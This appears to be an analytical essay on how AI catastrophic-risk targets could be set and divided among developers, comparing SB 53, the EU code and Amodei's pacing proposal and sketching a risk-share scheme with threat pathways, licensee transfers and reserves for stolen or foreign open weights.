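A risk target needs a harm, a probability and a period. SB 53 specifies only the harm, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in "a single incident". It covers any "foreseeable and material" risk of such harm but does not give a probability.

Counting deaths by incident means that a model could cause ten separate accidents that kill 20 people each, 200 in total, without any one accident reaching the threshold. The law also does not define an incident, so lawyers could argue over whether ten hospital failures in one week were one incident or ten.

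The definition also requires the model to have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. If a criminal gang closely directed a model's attack on a power grid, the attack would therefore seem to fall outside the definition, however many people died. A regulator that copied this list of pathways when dividing a target would leave out much of the cyber risk in the worked example.

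SB 53 handles one problem with marginal risk well, which is that the baseline could rise with each model release. It excludes harm from information that people could already find in much the same form, but only if they could find it outside a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a competitor's model gives it too.

The European code comes closest to setting a limit. Before release, the provider must decide whether the model's risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers choose how much risk to accept but must define it in advance, using measurable tiers based on capabilities. This makes it harder to relax the standard just before a release.

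But acceptable models can still add up to an unacceptable total. In the worked example, if every provider accepted a risk of 10 in 10,000 per model, B's five models at 6 each would all pass, while A's single model would fail, although both providers pose a total risk of 30. Providers might also choose different tolerances. Because the tiers describe capabilities, a regulator could not add the tiers up to see whether a society's target had been met.

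### Amodei's outline

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation in November that would combine units in another way. Lifland (2026) quotes its main parts in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Companies would assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, so this duty attaches to training runs and internal deployments. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and embedded evaluators would examine the company as a whole.

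The government could also block a release, a training run or an internal deployment that posed an unacceptable risk. A company with a much more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later models. The wait would apply only to this use. If the company released the model during the wait, somebody would have to stop rival developers from using it for their own AI research.

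Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself, a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland's modelling suggests that the 14-day wait matters more. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later. The six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues in the meantime. These are medians with very wide uncertainty, but they give reason to doubt that controlling training runs alone would slow a developer much.

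Lifland would rather cap the computing power companies may use for AI research than block models that cross capability thresholds without adequate safeguards. Lifland still supports giving the government the power to block such models, but expects bitter arguments over what counts as unacceptable, which the quoted principles do not define numerically.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting liability "apportioned based on fault". If something went wrong, a court could then divide the damages among a developer, a host and a customer. That is probably fairer than the nuclear rule, which makes the operator liable for everything, but it doesn't set limits in advance on how much risk each of them may create.

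David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit large companies and burden their smaller rivals. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that big labs can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell "a single model family". He thinks the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

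The strength of this objection depends on the unit. If every model needs a $2 million assessment, a lab with a family of three models pays $6 million, while a company that makes 300 small models for business customers pays $600 million. If only models above 10²⁶ FLOP need an assessment, the second company pays nothing. The parts of the outline that Lifland quotes are about frontier models and frontier companies, so Sacks's point about custom models looks weak against them.

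His more general point is stronger. A start-up that reached the frontier would face much the same fixed costs as Anthropic, with far less revenue to pay them. Risk shares would make this worse if incumbents held all of them. VandeHei and Allen also mention the usual reply about small models, that people can download and customise them until few guardrails remain. That is a good reason to set aside part of a target for small models, but a weak reason to put each of them through the audits a frontier lab faces.

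### A combined scheme

These pieces could be combined into a scheme that does assign numbers. The version below is new and untested. It uses the three developers from the worked example, where A and B each pose a risk of 30 in 10,000 a year, C poses 20, and the target is 40. All later figures use the same units.

The regulator first reserves 10 of the target for sources with no holder it can reach. Half covers the private copies of C's model, which C published before the scheme began. The other half covers stolen weights, small developers and dangers nobody has listed.

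That leaves 30 for the developers, and only developers hold binding shares. With a reserve of V, a target of T and n developers, equal division gives each one

(T − V) / n = (40 − 10) / 3 = 10.

A and B must each cut 20, and C must cut 5 from the 15 that its hosts account for. Equal division avoids rewarding whoever was most reckless in the past. Developers could gain by splitting into several companies, but an affiliate test like California's would prevent most of that.

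Each developer then divides its share among threat pathways, which work like sub-accounts. The first three rows show each developer's allotments, and the last row gives the total for each pathway.

| | Biological attack | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| All three | 10 | 15 | 5 | 30 |

The health department can read down the first column to see how much risk of biological attack the companies plan to create, and prepare for it. Reading across a row shows whether a company is within its share.

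In this scheme, models and deployments supply the evidence for each entry but get no shares of their own. Tests of A's model help estimate how much it would improve an attacker's chances, while logs from A's public service show how often people try to misuse it. Registering one model as five would not change the shares, because the evidence from all five would go into the same row.

Before a large training run, the developer would notify the regulator and forecast how much risk the new model will add. If A is already at 10 and expects a successor to add 3, it would have to show which other risks it will cut by 3 before starting the run. The forecast would be rough, but the regulator could still delay the run.

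### Counting the same risk twice

Suppose D, a software company, licenses one of B's models, fine-tunes it to answer hacking questions that B's version refuses, and serves it to customers. The fine-tuning raises the risk posed by D's service from 2 to 3. The regulator counts 6 if B and D both report the full risk, and nothing if each leaves the reporting to the other.

Current law mostly leaves B responsible. In Europe, D would normally become the provider of the modified model only if its changes passed the one-third compute test. California's definition appears to cover a company only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations, and D would use far fewer. Under the New York governor's memo on signing the RAISE Act, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a developer reporting an incident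 with a model that an unaffiliated company has modified may describe the limits of what it knows. That is sensible for an incident report, but someone still has to supply a figure for a risk account.

The combined scheme could count D's service once, at 3. B would remain responsible for the 2 and transfer 1 from its own share to D, which would have to keep the extra risk within that limit. B's share would fall to 9, D would get 1, and the total would stay at 30. Until D registered, B would be responsible for all 3, which would give it a reason to choose its licensees carefully.

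B will probably argue that D's changes caused nearly all of the risk, and D will argue the opposite. An error in the 3 itself could raise the permitted total, while an error in dividing it between them would only be unfair to one company.

### Stolen and open weights

Theft is harder to handle. Suppose A's share already includes a 5% annual chance that someone steals its weights, and that the stolen copy would then pose a risk of 20. That adds 1 (5% of 20) to A's account. If the theft happens, the copy poses the full risk of 20, but A has set aside only 1 to cover it.

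The reserve has 5 left after covering C's old private copies. To stay within the target of 40, the regulator would have to cut the developers' combined share from 30 to 15. Dividing that equally would leave each developer with 5. If A lost its whole share first, B and C would still drop from 10 to 7.5 each because of a failure in A's security. A would have to close. The prospect of closure is a strong incentive to guard the weights, but closing A would not recover them.

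The regulator also has to learn that weights have been stolen. California and New York treat the theft of weights as a reportable incident in its own right only if it results in death or injury. Developers then have 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in New York. A scheme of risk shares would need developers to report the theft itself, before anyone was hurt.

Open-weight models are easier to account for when the regulator has authority over the developer. If C publishes the weights of a new model, the model's highest likely annual risk, say 4, stays in C's account instead of moving to the reserve. But if a developer in another country publishes a model that poses a risk of 8, the whole amount goes to the reserve, which has room for only 5. Each domestic developer's allowance then falls by 1 to cover the excess.

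A few more releases like that could use up the domestic developers' shares. This is the weakest part of the scheme, because the reserve is only a forecast of what other people will do. Government agencies could reduce the risk by hardening hospitals' computers or stockpiling vaccines, since these measures protect against stolen and foreign models as well as domestic ones. At some point the regulator would have to admit that the target can't be met, however it is divided among companies.

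### Trading between pathways

Suppose A wants to move 2 from cyberattack to loss of control. Its entries become 2, 1 and 7, which still add up to 10. If every pathway is measured by its chance of causing the same harm, the trade leaves A's estimated total risk unchanged. But if A has underestimated loss of control by a factor of ten, the extra 2 is really 20. Developers would be tempted to move risk into the pathways where the evidence is weakest, because nobody could show that they had exceeded their share.

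Trades can also concentrate risk. If all three developers put their whole shares into cyberattack, that column would rise from 15 to 30, twice what the cyber security agency had planned for. Banerjee and Raju's looser condition, which limits only the overall budget, would allow this. Their stricter condition, which sets a fixed budget for each part, would prevent it, but would also forbid trades that made everyone safer.

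A compromise would be to set a stricter exchange rate to allow for uncertainty and to cap the total in each column. For example, A might have to give up 3 of cyber risk for each 1 of loss-of-control risk it gained, and the cyber column might be capped at 18. There would also need to be a rule for sharing the room under the cap. If A used the spare 3 first, B could not make the same trade and would no doubt ask why A was entitled to it.

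### The case for a single unit

The scheme now has developer shares, sub-accounts, ceilings, exchange rates, transfers and a reserve. With eight developers and six pathways, there would be 48 entries to estimate. Companies could contest each entry and argue about which pathway a danger belongs to. If the regulator instead gave each developer one number, it would have only eight shares to defend, and the public could understand them.

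The finer numbers may not mean much. If a developer's total of 10 could be anywhere from 3 to 30, nobody can tell whether its cyber risk is 2 or 3. Dividing a poor estimate into six parts creates more numbers to dispute without adding evidence. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a related argument in defense of the state laws, saying that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up, so lawmakers should begin by requiring transparency.

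Even with one number per developer, the regulator would need a compute or revenue test to decide whom to cover, evidence from models and deployments, and some allowance for copies that nobody controls. It could do without binding limits on pathways. Developers could report their risk by pathway, and the regulator could add limits later if it saw them shifting risk towards whatever was hardest to measure.
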